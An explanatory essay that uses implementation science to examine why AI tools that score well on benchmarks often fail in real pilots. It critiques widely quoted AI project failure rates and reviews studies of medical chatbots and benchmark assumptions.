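# Why AI pilots that pass benchmarks fail in the field: an implementation-science account

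## What implementation science studies and what it means for an AI pilot to pass or fail

Implementation science is the study of how practices backed by good evidence come into routine use, and why many never do. It began in health care, where researchers noticed that proving a treatment works does little to make clinicians give it. Organisations that buy artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. A system scores well in testing, a hospital or company tries it, and some months later nobody uses it or nobody can find a benefit.

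In an invented example, a hospital buys a tool that reads patients' records and predicts who will become dangerously ill within a day. The developer tests it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Here the benchmark uses 10,000 old records with known outcomes, and the tool identifies nine in ten of the patients who deteriorated. The hospital then runs a three-month pilot on one ward. A pilot is a limited trial in a real organisation to decide whether to extend the tool. The warnings appear in a tab of the records system that nurses rarely open, and a nurse who does see one has usually called the doctor already. The number of transfers to intensive care does not change. The tool's benchmark score was high, but its field performance, meaning its effect on the outcomes that matter when ordinary users work with it under ordinary conditions, was nil. Because hardly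 anyone used the tool, the pilot did not show whether it could help patients.

### The delay between proof and routine use

In the early 1990s, the movement for evidence-based medicine asked clinicians to base their decisions on the best current research. *What is Implementation Science* (Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues, 2026), an introduction for specialists in medical imaging, describes the movement's assumption that clinicians would adopt good evidence once it existed. Often they adopted it very late or not at all, and implementation science began as an attempt to find out why. *Making sense of implementation theories, models and frameworks* (Nilsen, 2015) gives the usual definition of the field: the scientific study of methods that promote the systematic uptake of research findings and other evidence-based practices into routine care.

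The often-repeated figure of 17 years for research to reach practice, which Fayaz-Bakhsh and colleagues also cite, is less certain than it sounds. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) re-examines its source, a 2000 article by Balas and Boren. Balas and Boren got 17 years by averaging earlier studies. They also estimated that, in nine clinical areas, use of a landmark finding grew by about 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a finding takes 15.6 years to reach half of practice, of which 6.3 are spent getting the evidence into reviews and textbooks and 9.3 getting it from there to patients.

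The average is also weak because, as Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) point out in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Balas and Boren reached it by adding up studies of separate stages. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, which makes the total 17 to 23 years. More recently, Khan and colleagues reported similar delays in *So what?*, ranging from 13 to 21 years and averaging 15 for five cancer-control practices. The delay seems to be long and to vary a lot.

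Delay is not necessarily bad. Slote Morris and colleagues mention that doctors gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine preventively for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. A hospital that is slow to adopt an unproven AI model may be right to wait.

### How it differs from its neighbours

Clinical trials test whether a treatment works, while implementation research studies how to get people to use a treatment that does. Fayaz-Bakhsh and colleagues borrow a deliberately unscientific explanation of this difference from a teaching paper by Curran and colleagues, which calls the treatment or tool "the thing." Effectiveness research looks at whether the thing works, and implementation research looks at how best to help people and places do the thing.

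Usability research asks whether a person can operate the tool without confusion or error. A nurse may find the warning screen clear and still never look at it. Usability research typically comes before launch, so Peek, Capurro and colleagues (2025) left it out of *Bridging the Gap*, their review of AI decision support in clinics. Change management, the business practice of steering an organisation through a change, is closer to implementation science. But it focuses on one organisation, while implementation science tries to learn things that also hold in other hospitals.

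Implementation science fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that the practice being implemented deserves to spread. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) extends the field's definition to automated decision systems and keeps this assumption by referring to "evidence-based" systems. But according to Fayaz-Bakhsh and colleagues, most AI imaging studies stop at proof of concept or at tests on past data. An AI pilot therefore often has to test at the same time whether the system works and whether people will use it.

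There is little research on the second question. Peek and colleagues found 31 recent papers on putting AI decision support into clinical practice. Twenty-two examined the views of clinicians and other stakeholders, and only three tested whether implementation was feasible.

### Efficacy and effectiveness

Efficacy is whether something works under favourable, controlled conditions, while effectiveness is whether it works in routine use. An efficacy trial of the ward tool might have two enthusiastic nurses, freed from other duties, respond to every warning, whereas an effectiveness trial would leave the warnings to whoever was on shift.

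*The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* criticizes the inconsistent use of "efficacy" and "effectiveness" in studies of short counselling for drinkers. It also warns against going straight to large effectiveness trials when the evidence for a new application is thin, a practice it attributes to political pressure for quick results. Companies often roll out chatbots under similar pressure and with similarly thin evidence.

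Kim (2019) observes in *Making Every Study Count* that many educational programmes succeed in controlled efficacy trials and then show no effect in follow-up effectiveness trials. Kim suggests that the later result can reveal differences in context that the efficacy trial hid, including barriers to carrying out the programme. A benchmark score is earlier-stage evidence than either kind of trial, because it involves no patients or users.

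### Eight ways to measure how well people put a tool to use

In *Outcomes for implementation research* (2011), Enola Proctor and colleagues distinguished a treatment's effect on patients from the success of the effort to get it used. They proposed eight measures of that effort, which they called implementation outcomes. The examples here use the invented ward tool.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
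|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Users find the tool agreeable or satisfactory | Nurses say they do not mind the warnings |
| Adoption | People or organisations decide to use it, or start to | The ward switches the tool on |
| Appropriateness | It seems to fit the setting or the problem | Nurses agree that their ward spots decline too late |
| Feasibility | The setting can actually run it | Warnings arrive within minutes on the ward's old computers |
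| Fidelity | Staff use it as its designers intended | A nurse re-examines each flagged patient within half an hour |
| Cost | What the effort of implementation costs | Integration with the records system, training and hours lost to false alarms |
| Penetration | The share of eligible people it reaches | The tool covers 120 of the 400 patients it could monitor |
| Sustainability | Use continues as part of normal operations | Nurses still answer warnings two years after the project team has left |

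Implementation scientists often use "uptake" as another word for adoption, but separating the two is useful for AI. A hospital adopts a tool by switching it on, while uptake is the extent to which the intended users see its output and act on it.

Some of the eight outcomes are more informative than others about what people do. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) cites Lyon and Bruns's distinction between perceptual outcomes (acceptability, appropriateness, feasibility) and behavioural ones (adoption, fidelity, penetration). The distinction matters because nurses can like a tool without using it. Of the 400 studies reviewed, 52% examined acceptability, 39% fidelity, 16% penetration and 8% cost. Few tested whether better implementation outcomes led to better results for patients, so the link is supported more by logic than by data.

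Evidence on behaviour is even patchier in health technology. *Application of frameworks for health technology implementation in primary and secondary care* (Ghosal and Kontopantelis, 2026) reviewed 95 studies, about one in seven of them on AI. All reported adoption, often without supporting data, but only 8% assessed fidelity and 11% penetration. This may be partly because a course of therapy comes with a manual, whereas many AI tools come with no instructions on what the user should do with the output, so there is no standard for assessing fidelity.

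Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, break fidelity down into what content is delivered, how often, for how long and to how many of the intended people. They also cite a study in which family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations as vague ones. An AI output such as "This patient is at high risk" is a vague recommendation because it doesn't specify what the doctor should do.

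### Intervention failure and implementation failure

A pilot that shows no benefit may have failed in one of two ways. In an intervention failure, people used the tool as intended and it did not help. In an implementation failure, people did not use the tool, or did not use it as intended, so the pilot did not test whether it could help.

| | Benefit | No benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Used as intended** | Success | Intervention failure |
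| **Not used as intended** | Something else probably helped, or partial use was enough | Implementation failure; the tool's worth is still unknown |

An evaluator who measures only the outcome can't tell whether a tool doesn't work or staff didn't use it. In a hypothetical hospital, 10% of flagged patients normally end up in intensive care, and a prompt response to the warning would cut that to 8%. In a pilot with 1,000 flagged patients, there would be about 80 transfers if nurses answered every warning, and about 98 if they answered one in ten. With a worthless tool there would be about 100. The difference between 98 and 100 is too small to detect in a pilot of that size, so the hospital would discard the useful tool just as it would a worthless one.

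Without a measure of fidelity, nobody can tell whether a lack of impact comes from poor implementation or from the programme itself. Carroll and colleagues call this confusion a Type III error. Fidelity should be easier to measure for software than for psychotherapy, because a log can record who opened which warning, although it will not record whether the nurse then did anything.

Real cases fit the two-by-two table less neatly. Mann, Shaw and colleagues (2019) examined a British trial called 3D in *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result*. In the trial, general practices gave people with three or more long-term conditions two comprehensive reviews in place of scattered appointments. The trial covered 33 practices and 1,546 patients and found no effect on quality of life. Mann and colleagues analysed delivery before they knew that result. Only 49% of patients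 had received both reviews, and another 30% had received part of what the trial intended. But staff delivered more than 90% of the planned components in the reviews they completed.

That was partly an implementation failure. Practices lost staff, and the reviews reached the fewest patients where only one or two administrators arranged them. But clinicians also lacked the skills for the planning conversations central to the review, and the trial's design provided only two short training sessions. Mann and colleagues concluded that both kinds of failure had contributed, and that when the two cannot be separated, it is more useful to ask which causes of poor use a redesign could change.

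The same difficulty arises for the ward tool. If nurses miss the warnings because the designers put them in a tab nobody opens, the answer depends on whether "the tool" means the prediction model alone or the model and its screen.

### Frameworks

Researchers have collected a great many causes of poor use and arranged them in frameworks. In this field a framework is a set of categories for describing what happens during implementation. Nilsen is clear that frameworks do not explain anything by themselves and compares them to checklists. More than 100 exist, by the count in *Implementation research in Primary Care (Part 2)*, and three of Nilsen's types do most of the work:

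- Process models lay out the steps from research to routine use.
- Determinant frameworks list determinants, the features of the tool, the people or the setting that help or hinder its use. The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) is the best-known example.
- Evaluation frameworks name the results to measure. Proctor's eight outcomes belong here, as does RE-AIM, which covers reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance.

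Another framework, NASSS, rates how complex a technology project is. Nilsen found that determinant frameworks differ more in wording than in substance, which is some reassurance that the main influences on implementation they identify are real.

Researchers who study decision support have used these frameworks inconsistently. Peek and colleagues describe a review by Hogg and colleagues of 202 qualitative studies of clinical decision support, about half of them on AI. Only about a third of the studies applied any theory, model or framework, and 40 of the 50 that were used appeared only once, which makes the findings hard to combine.

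### What "pass" and "fail" can mean

People say an AI tool has "passed" on the basis of at least three kinds of evidence. A benchmark score shows how often its answers were right on fixed tasks. A demonstration shows it can handle chosen cases when someone who knows it well is using it. A successful pilot shows that staff used it in a real setting and that the organisation was satisfied enough to extend it. The pilot is much the strongest evidence of the three, but what it establishes depends on what the organisers measured, and pilot conditions can be easier than routine work. Liu and colleagues note that clinicians in a trial may give a tool more attention than they otherwise would. They also cite a digital health service that did well in a pilot but proved ineffective in a larger trial. The non-profit behind it had few staff, so each additional patient slowed the help that others received.

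"Failed" is at least as loose a term. It can mean that a tool was not adopted, which is a matter of degree. Evidence & Policy Blog's *Learning from failure* (2024) distinguishes treatments that American community health centres never began to use from those they did not use widely or fully. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the pilot provided little evidence about whether the recommendations were good.

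A tool may also be used without bringing any benefit, or may do harm. Universities that predict which students will struggle have responded with automated emails, extra coursework and advising meetings, but Liu and colleagues report that none of these has consistently improved student outcomes. They also cite an argument that showing risk scores to students and schools, with no added support, can do more harm than good.

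Withdrawal is a decision rather than a result. An organisation can keep a harmful tool for years, or drop a useful one when the budget runs out. In the 3D trial, one practice stopped delivering the reviews because of staffing crises, not because of whether the reviews worked. A count of withdrawn AI projects will include some that stopped for similarly unrelated reasons, and will leave out useless tools that are still running.

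## What the counts of failed and abandoned AI projects measure

Published failure rates for AI projects range from about 30% to 95%. Both the projects and the definitions of failure vary, and an invented example shows how much the definition alone can change the rate.

Two years ago, a group of companies started 100 AI pilots. They have since cancelled 30, and 45 are still pilots. The other 25 are in production, meaning staff use them in everyday work, and 5 of those have a measured financial return.

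| What counts as failure | Pilots that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company cancelled the pilot | 30 | 30% |
| The pilot has not reached production | 30 + 45 | 75% |
| Nobody has measured a return | 30 + 45 + 20 | 95% |

The 75% rate includes both pilots that need three more months and pilots that have been abandoned, without distinguishing between them. The 95% rate also includes 20 tools in daily use, some of which may be well worth having.

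Counting companies instead of pilots changes the result again. Suppose ten companies ran ten pilots each, and 30 of the 100 pilots were cancelled. If every company cancelled three, no company abandoned most of its pilots, but if five companies cancelled six each and the rest cancelled none, half of the companies did.

None of these rates takes account of whether staff used the tools as intended, so none separates intervention failure from implementation failure.

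### MIT NANDA's 95%

The best-known figure, 95%, comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (July 2025), a report on how businesses use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, designs protocols for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. By late August newspapers were reporting the figure as the failure rate of corporate AI pilots, and Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, listed it among the supposed reasons for that week's fall in technology shares.

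According to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail*, the research drew on more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Press accounts inflated these numbers; Kahn, for instance, reported 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees.

The 95% figure is the share of organisations studied that had not put an AI tool built for a specific task into production. Of all the organisations, 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) pointed out that 80% had never run a pilot, so they could not have had one fail. Among those that did run one, about a quarter succeeded.

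The MIT NANDA report added to the confusion by using the 5% figure for three different quantities. In different passages, 5% is the share of organisations that get any return, of pilots that bring in millions, and of custom tools that reach production. It is unlikely that all three shares are 5%.

Wiblin's figure of one quarter is a better reading of the count, but it is hardly more reliable as an estimate. If the count comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin suspects, then about ten organisations ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between roughly 7% and 65%. MIT NANDA describes the figures only as "directionally accurate" and warns that organisations may have defined success differently.

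MIT NANDA counted a tool as successful if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Wiblin also objects that this standard was extremely high, since it excluded projects that broke even or would turn a profit next year. The effect did have to be large, but nobody had to measure it, and a gain in productivity was enough.

The count also leaves out most of the AI that people at these organisations were using. MIT NANDA reports that about 83% of pilots of general-purpose chatbots progressed to implementation. At more than 90% of the companies, staff regularly used personal AI tools for work, often without telling the IT department. A company with no successful pilot can therefore still have many staff who use AI.

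The report is also confusing about causes. MIT NANDA asked executives and frontline users to rate how often they met various barriers. Resistance to new tools came first and concern about the model's output quality second. MIT NANDA nevertheless concludes that the core barrier is a "learning gap", meaning that most tools do not retain feedback, adapt to their context or improve with use. Kahn took the phrase to mean that companies had not learned how to use the tools, which moves the blame from the product to the buyer.

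The authors recommend agents with memory as the remedy and name NANDA's own protocol as part of the infrastructure. Wiblin notes that all four authors work on agent systems. Kahn saw the same incentive but no sign that it had skewed the results.

Another widely repeated finding is that tools developed with outside vendors reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for tools built in-house. This is hard to reconcile with the count above, because any average of 33% and 67% is higher than a quarter. The two numbers also add up to 100%, and one heading in the report labels them as percentages of deployments, so they may be each approach's share of the successes rather than its success rate. The authors warn that companies that buy tools may differ from those that build them, so even a real difference in success rates would not show that buying works better.

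### Surveys that count companies

The claim that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI projects comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025). In October and November 2024, 1,006 survey respondents estimated what percentage of their organisation's AI projects in proof of concept, an early trial of whether an idea can work, ended before production. By their estimates, most of these projects ended before production in 42% of companies, up from 17% a year earlier.

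S&P Global also found that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept, which is much closer to a failure rate for projects but is quoted far less often. Kahn reported that the survey showed 42% of generative AI pilots were abandoned, but that figure was a share of companies, and the question covered AI of every kind. His version is close to the 46% figure only by coincidence.

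S&P Global attributes the rise in abandonment from 17% to 42% to haste. The share of organisations with generative AI in production rose from 41% to 60% over the same year, and managers were under pressure to deliver. This explanation is plausible, but two surveys cannot establish it. A company that goes from five careful projects to fifty cheap experiments will probably abandon a larger share, even if more projects succeed than before.

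The comparison between companies is more useful. Of respondents at organisations that abandoned fewer projects than average, 54% considered whether the necessary data was available when choosing projects, compared with 42% at organisations that abandoned more than average. Considering speed of delivery made no apparent difference.

A newer figure was misreported in the same way as the 42%. In September 2026 The News International published *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026). For its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Deloitte asked 3,235 directors and senior executives, in August and September 2025, to estimate what percentage of their AI experiments had gone into production. A quarter of them said 40% or more. The headline presents this share of respondents as a share of pilots, a finding Deloitte's report does not contain, although the article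 beneath it describes the result more or less correctly.

Given Deloitte's published result, the true share of pilots that reached production could be well below 25% or far above it. Suppose each respondent's organisation ran the same number of experiments. If a quarter of the organisations moved exactly 40% of their experiments into production and the others moved none, the overall share is 10%. If a quarter moved all of their experiments and the others moved just under 40%, it is about 55%.

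In Deloitte's survey, 54% of respondents expected to reach the 40% mark within three to six months. Executives' expectations about AI deserve some caution. In McKinsey's 2025 annual survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year. A year later, only 14% of respondents at organisations using AI reported that it had.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 and measured success by profit. Of the respondents, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and also called its effect significant, yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. The remainders, 63%, 94% and 20%, could each be reported as a failure rate, but none describes pilots.

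Company-wide profit is also a poor measure of a single tool's effect. McKinsey found that even respondents who saw no effect on total earnings reported financial gains in particular departments. A tool that saves each of 40 clerks an hour a day is a success by most standards, but its effect would be too small to notice in a large bank's accounts.

All of these surveys depend on people reporting on their own organisations. A respondent may not know how many projects a company of 50,000 people has dropped, and may have sponsored some of them. Many of the organisations that run the surveys also have a commercial interest in AI. Deloitte and McKinsey, for example, advise companies on it. *From Pilot to Production* (2025), a survey by the software vendor Prove AI, found that 68% of respondents had a custom AI solution in production. MIT NANDA put the figure for task-specific tools at 5% the same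 year. Prove AI had surveyed business leaders whose job was to oversee AI deployments, so companies with no deployments were unlikely to appear in its sample.

### RAND's 80% and Gartner's forecasts

In 2024 the American research institute RAND wrote that "by some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail", twice the rate for information technology (IT) projects without AI. RAND was citing other research, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* states, but people now cite the figure as RAND's own finding. For its own study, RAND interviewed 65 AI experts about why projects fail, and those interviews could not produce a failure rate. The figure has also become more precise with repetition. *RAND und Gartner enthüllen Produktivitätslücke*, an article on the German business site MyBusinessFuture, gives it as 80.3% and credits RAND.

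The interviews are more informative than the number. According to ITPro's summary, projects failed because of technical obstacles, because people misunderstood what AI could do, and because agile development, which builds software in short cycles, suited AI work badly. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most interviewees were engineers without management roles. Engineers may be quicker to see their managers' mistakes than their own, so interviews with managers might well have produced a different list.

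The claim that AI projects fail at "twice the rate" of ordinary IT projects is no more reliable than the 80% figure. It implies that ordinary IT projects fail about 40% of the time. But *More than 80% of AI Projects Fail, Rand Study Finds* (2024), a post on the telecoms blog IP Carrier, gives a rule-of-thumb failure rate of up to 70%, and reports that only 6.4% of large US federal IT projects succeeded between 2003 and 2012. An 80% failure rate is twice the 40% baseline, slightly worse than 70%, and better than the federal record. Because these baselines rest on different definitions of failure, we can't use them to tell whether AI projects fail unusually often.

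In July 2024, the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept. It expected the reasons to be poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs or unclear business value.

The forecast probably came true. MyBusinessFuture reports that Gartner later said companies had shelved more than half of such projects by the deadline, but the report gives no sample or method. S&P Global's survey also supports this, since the average organisation was already scrapping 46% of its AI proofs of concept in late 2024, though that figure includes other kinds of AI. The forecast was a fairly safe one, because "at least 30%" would be correct whether the share was 31% or 90%.

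MyBusinessFuture also attributes to Gartner a forecast that companies will cancel 60% of AI projects by the end of 2026 because of inadequate data. The forecast period ends this month. Checking the forecast properly would require knowing how many projects companies cancelled and why, and they rarely publish either.

### What case records add

Records of individual systems do include reasons. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) uses two sets of cases to study why organisations give up on AI. It defines abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop building or using a system, before or after deployment.

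The first set came from a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 91 involved an abandoned system, and in 77 of these the system had already been deployed. For the other set, Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems. At least nine of those were abandoned before deployment, at stages such as data collection or model evaluation.

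Chappidi and Singh sorted the reasons into six categories. A system can appear in several rows of the table, and the ranges reflect small discrepancies between the paper's text and its own table.

| Reason | Examples | Incident repository (91 systems) | Practitioner survey (12 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from users, employees or campaigners | 45–48 | 6 |
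| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection, liability | 37–38 | 1 |
| Development challenges | Missing data, poor model performance | 23–26 | 11 |
| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities, no backing from leaders | 3–10 | 8 |
| Resource constraints | Cost, lack of expertise | 4 | 6 |

The survey column leaves out five systems that Chappidi and Singh include in their totals. Practitioners thought their organisations should have abandoned these five, but the organisations went ahead with them.

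Organisations appear to drop AI systems before deployment because they cannot build them well or afford them, and after deployment because outsiders object. This makes some sense, because before launch only the team knows about a system, and its main worry is whether the system works. The people affected can complain, sue or call a journalist once the system is in use.

But the table exaggerates the difference, because a repository of controversies will be full of ethical complaints and a survey of builders will be full of building problems. The columns also separate the cases by source rather than by stage, and the repository's 91 systems include 14 that organisations abandoned before full deployment. The table therefore cannot show how much of the contrast is due to stage and how much to source. Twelve cases is also a very small sample.

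Public explanations can also mislead. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for spreading misinformation. When Stanford took it down, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. An analyst would classify the reason as resources or ethics depending on whether they relied on the spokesperson's statement or the press coverage.

The survey's detail is more helpful for anyone planning a pilot. One team gave up early on a tool to identify high-risk labour operations, partly because it could not get reliable data on which vessels had broken the rules. The developers of an algorithm to predict criminality also had no way to measure what they were predicting, but they abandoned it only after building it. In three of the 12 cases, practitioners said it was cheaper or easier to get the work done outside the organisation. Those projects ended,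 but the organisations may still have got the tools they wanted.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 systems that critics wanted abandoned because of actual or potential harm. Organisations had abandoned 24 and were still using the other 16. The researchers chose cases partly for how much public information existed about them, so these figures do not show that such campaigns succeed 60% of the time.

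Their timelines do show how long a harmful system can last. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. No one in the state could explain the cuts to one recipient, who had asked officials to return to human assessments. It took three years, a campaign and a state court ruling to end the algorithm's use. During that time, a survey that counted systems in production as successes would have included it.

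Both studies rely heavily on cases that became public, but most failures attract less attention. A pilot that a team stops mentioning in meetings leads to no court case or press report. Chappidi and Singh note that organisations document abandoned projects less well, and their respondents described 23 systems they considered justified and 12 they had abandoned. Johnson and colleagues suspect that pressure from shareholders and financial projections also led to some of the decisions they studied, but this would not appear in public sources.

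Some systems are abandoned only temporarily or in part. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later continued in Pittsburgh. The recruitment company HireVue dropped facial analysis from its screening software and kept the rest. Chappidi and Singh excluded cases like these, but a company answering a survey might count them as abandoned, as successful or not at all.

### When abandoning a project is the right decision

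A company runs a pilot to decide whether to use a tool more widely, and a pilot that could never lead to a "no" would be a waste of money. Yet every count discussed here treats an abandoned project as a bad result.

Suppose a company has five candidate tools, one of which works. A pilot costs $50,000, a full rollout costs $1 million, and the working tool is worth $4 million. If the company pilots all five and rolls out only the one that works, it spends $1.25 million and ends up $2.75 million ahead, with an abandonment rate of 80%. If it rolls out all five without pilots, it spends $5 million and loses $1 million, with an abandonment rate of 0%.

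The calculation assumes that the pilots correctly identify the tool that works. A pilot in which hardly anyone used the tool cannot do that, so a company that cancels because of it may be giving up the $4 million. A high abandonment rate could therefore mean that a company is good at stopping bad projects or bad at testing good ones. Chappidi and Singh accept that abandonment can prevent a useless or unethical system, and that it can also end a well-designed one that met practical obstacles.

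The counts leave out projects that never start, which may be the best ones to abandon. An IT manager at a manufacturer told S&P Global that the team keeps holding back AI projects proposed by executives because it sees little benefit over free chatbots. One of Chappidi and Singh's practitioners warned a client that an AI system for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client went ahead anyway. If that system is deployed, it would count as a project that reached production under both S&P Global's question and Deloitte's, whether or not it makes things up.

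## What a benchmark score assumes about users and decisions

Many AI projects begin because a model did well on a benchmark. To judge whether that is a good reason, test designers consider construct validity and external validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A diagnosis benchmark has poor construct validity if a model can pass by recalling textbook facts. External validity is whether the result carries over to other people and places. It is poor if the benchmark's cases come from one city hospital and the buyer is a rural clinic that sees different illnesses.

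Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) compares judging a model's clinical readiness by exam scores to judging a driver by the written test. The written test is a good measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road, but an examiner would be wrong to treat it as a measure of driving. Validity therefore depends on how someone uses a score as well as on the test.

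Clinical trials publish the criteria for who could take part, which helps readers judge whom the results apply to. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks and observes that such benchmarks rarely describe the patients or queries they contain. A hospital therefore has little to compare its own patients with, which makes it hard to judge whether a benchmark score will hold for them.

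### Medical chatbots with and without users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a large randomised experiment, with 1,298 adults in the UK, on what happens when people use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to reach an answer. Each participant received up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined having the symptoms. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a severe headache during an evening at the cinema.

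Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient might have. The researchers counted a participant's named conditions as correct if at least one was on that list.

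Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. Participants in three of the groups used an LLM, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Those in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
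| People using the LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more often than LLM users | No significant difference from LLM users |

The paper's abstract describes the LLM users as "no better than the control group" on both tasks, which understates how much worse they did at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. If a third of LLM users succeeded, that ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did.

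Some of the loss occurred because users left out information the models needed. Given the full scenario, the LLMs almost always named a relevant condition, but in conversation with users GPT-4o did so in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 users began with only part of the necessary information, though seven of them supplied more later.

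In one example from Bean and colleagues' study, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign that a doctor would have asked about. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency in the model, since the messages were very similar, but the missing detail may explain it.

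Users also left out some of the LLMs' correct suggestions. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. That fits the results for naming conditions, but it fits less well for the choice of action, which usually matters more to a patient. Even with the full scenario and no user involved, the LLMs chose the wrong action in 44% of cases.

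The experiment did not fully measure field performance. Participants were acting out symptoms for £2.25, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or panic. They were also members of the public, so the result may not hold for clinicians. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on cases of joint and immune disease. Those with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students knew enough medicine to assess the LLM's suggestions, but the two experiments also used different cases and scoring, so training may not fully explain the difference between their results.

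### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have predicted users' poor results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The LLMs' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same LLM on the matching scenario. In several cases, an LLM scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

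A more realistic benchmark simulates the patient with another LLM. Bean and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, consult one of the three LLMs and then answer the same two questions. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human participants' rates.

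The simulation barely showed which situations are hard, which would have made it useful even though it was too generous. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on choosing an action, and there was no sign of a relationship for naming conditions. The simulated patients were also strangely uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and LLM, they chose the right action either in all ten attempts or in none.

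Each of these comparisons uses only ten scenarios per LLM, so the study could have missed a modest relationship for naming conditions. The study also tried only one way of simulating patients, with a short prompt. Its results are good evidence against trusting that method, but weaker evidence against simulation in general.

### Task assumptions and outcome assumptions

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) sorts a benchmark's assumptions by the data needed to test them. A buyer can use this to decide what data to collect, whereas construct and external validity only describe what can be wrong with a benchmark.

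Task assumptions are assumptions about the conversation, such as that the person asking supplies all the facts, or asks one question and stops. Researchers can test them by comparing benchmark prompts and replies with a sample of real ones. Task assumptions can fail even when no patient is typing. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which LLMs that did well on licensing exams performed up to 15% worse on cases from real hospital records.

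Outcome assumptions concern what happens after the conversation. A benchmark that scores the model's answer assumes that the user will accept it. Another assumption is that a proxy outcome, such as health workers' opinion of the tool in a study of Nigerian clinics, reflects better care. Testing either assumption requires evidence of what people do after the conversation.

Raman and colleagues applied the distinction to the experiment by Bean and colleagues, starting from the benchmark score for naming conditions and making the situation more realistic one step at a time.

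| Situation | Score | Points lost | Type of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors write a complete prompt and the model answers once | 95% | | |
| Patients write the prompt and the model answers once | 83% | 12 | Task |
| Patients and the model have a conversation | 64% | 19 | Task |
| Real users give the final answer | 34% | 30 | Outcome |

Raman and colleagues write the gap between deployment performance *R*<sub>D</sub> and benchmark performance *R*<sub>B</sub> as the sum of a contribution Γ from each assumption. Here the gap is 61 points, of which 31 come from task assumptions and 30 from the outcome step. They conclude that better benchmarks could address only about half of it.

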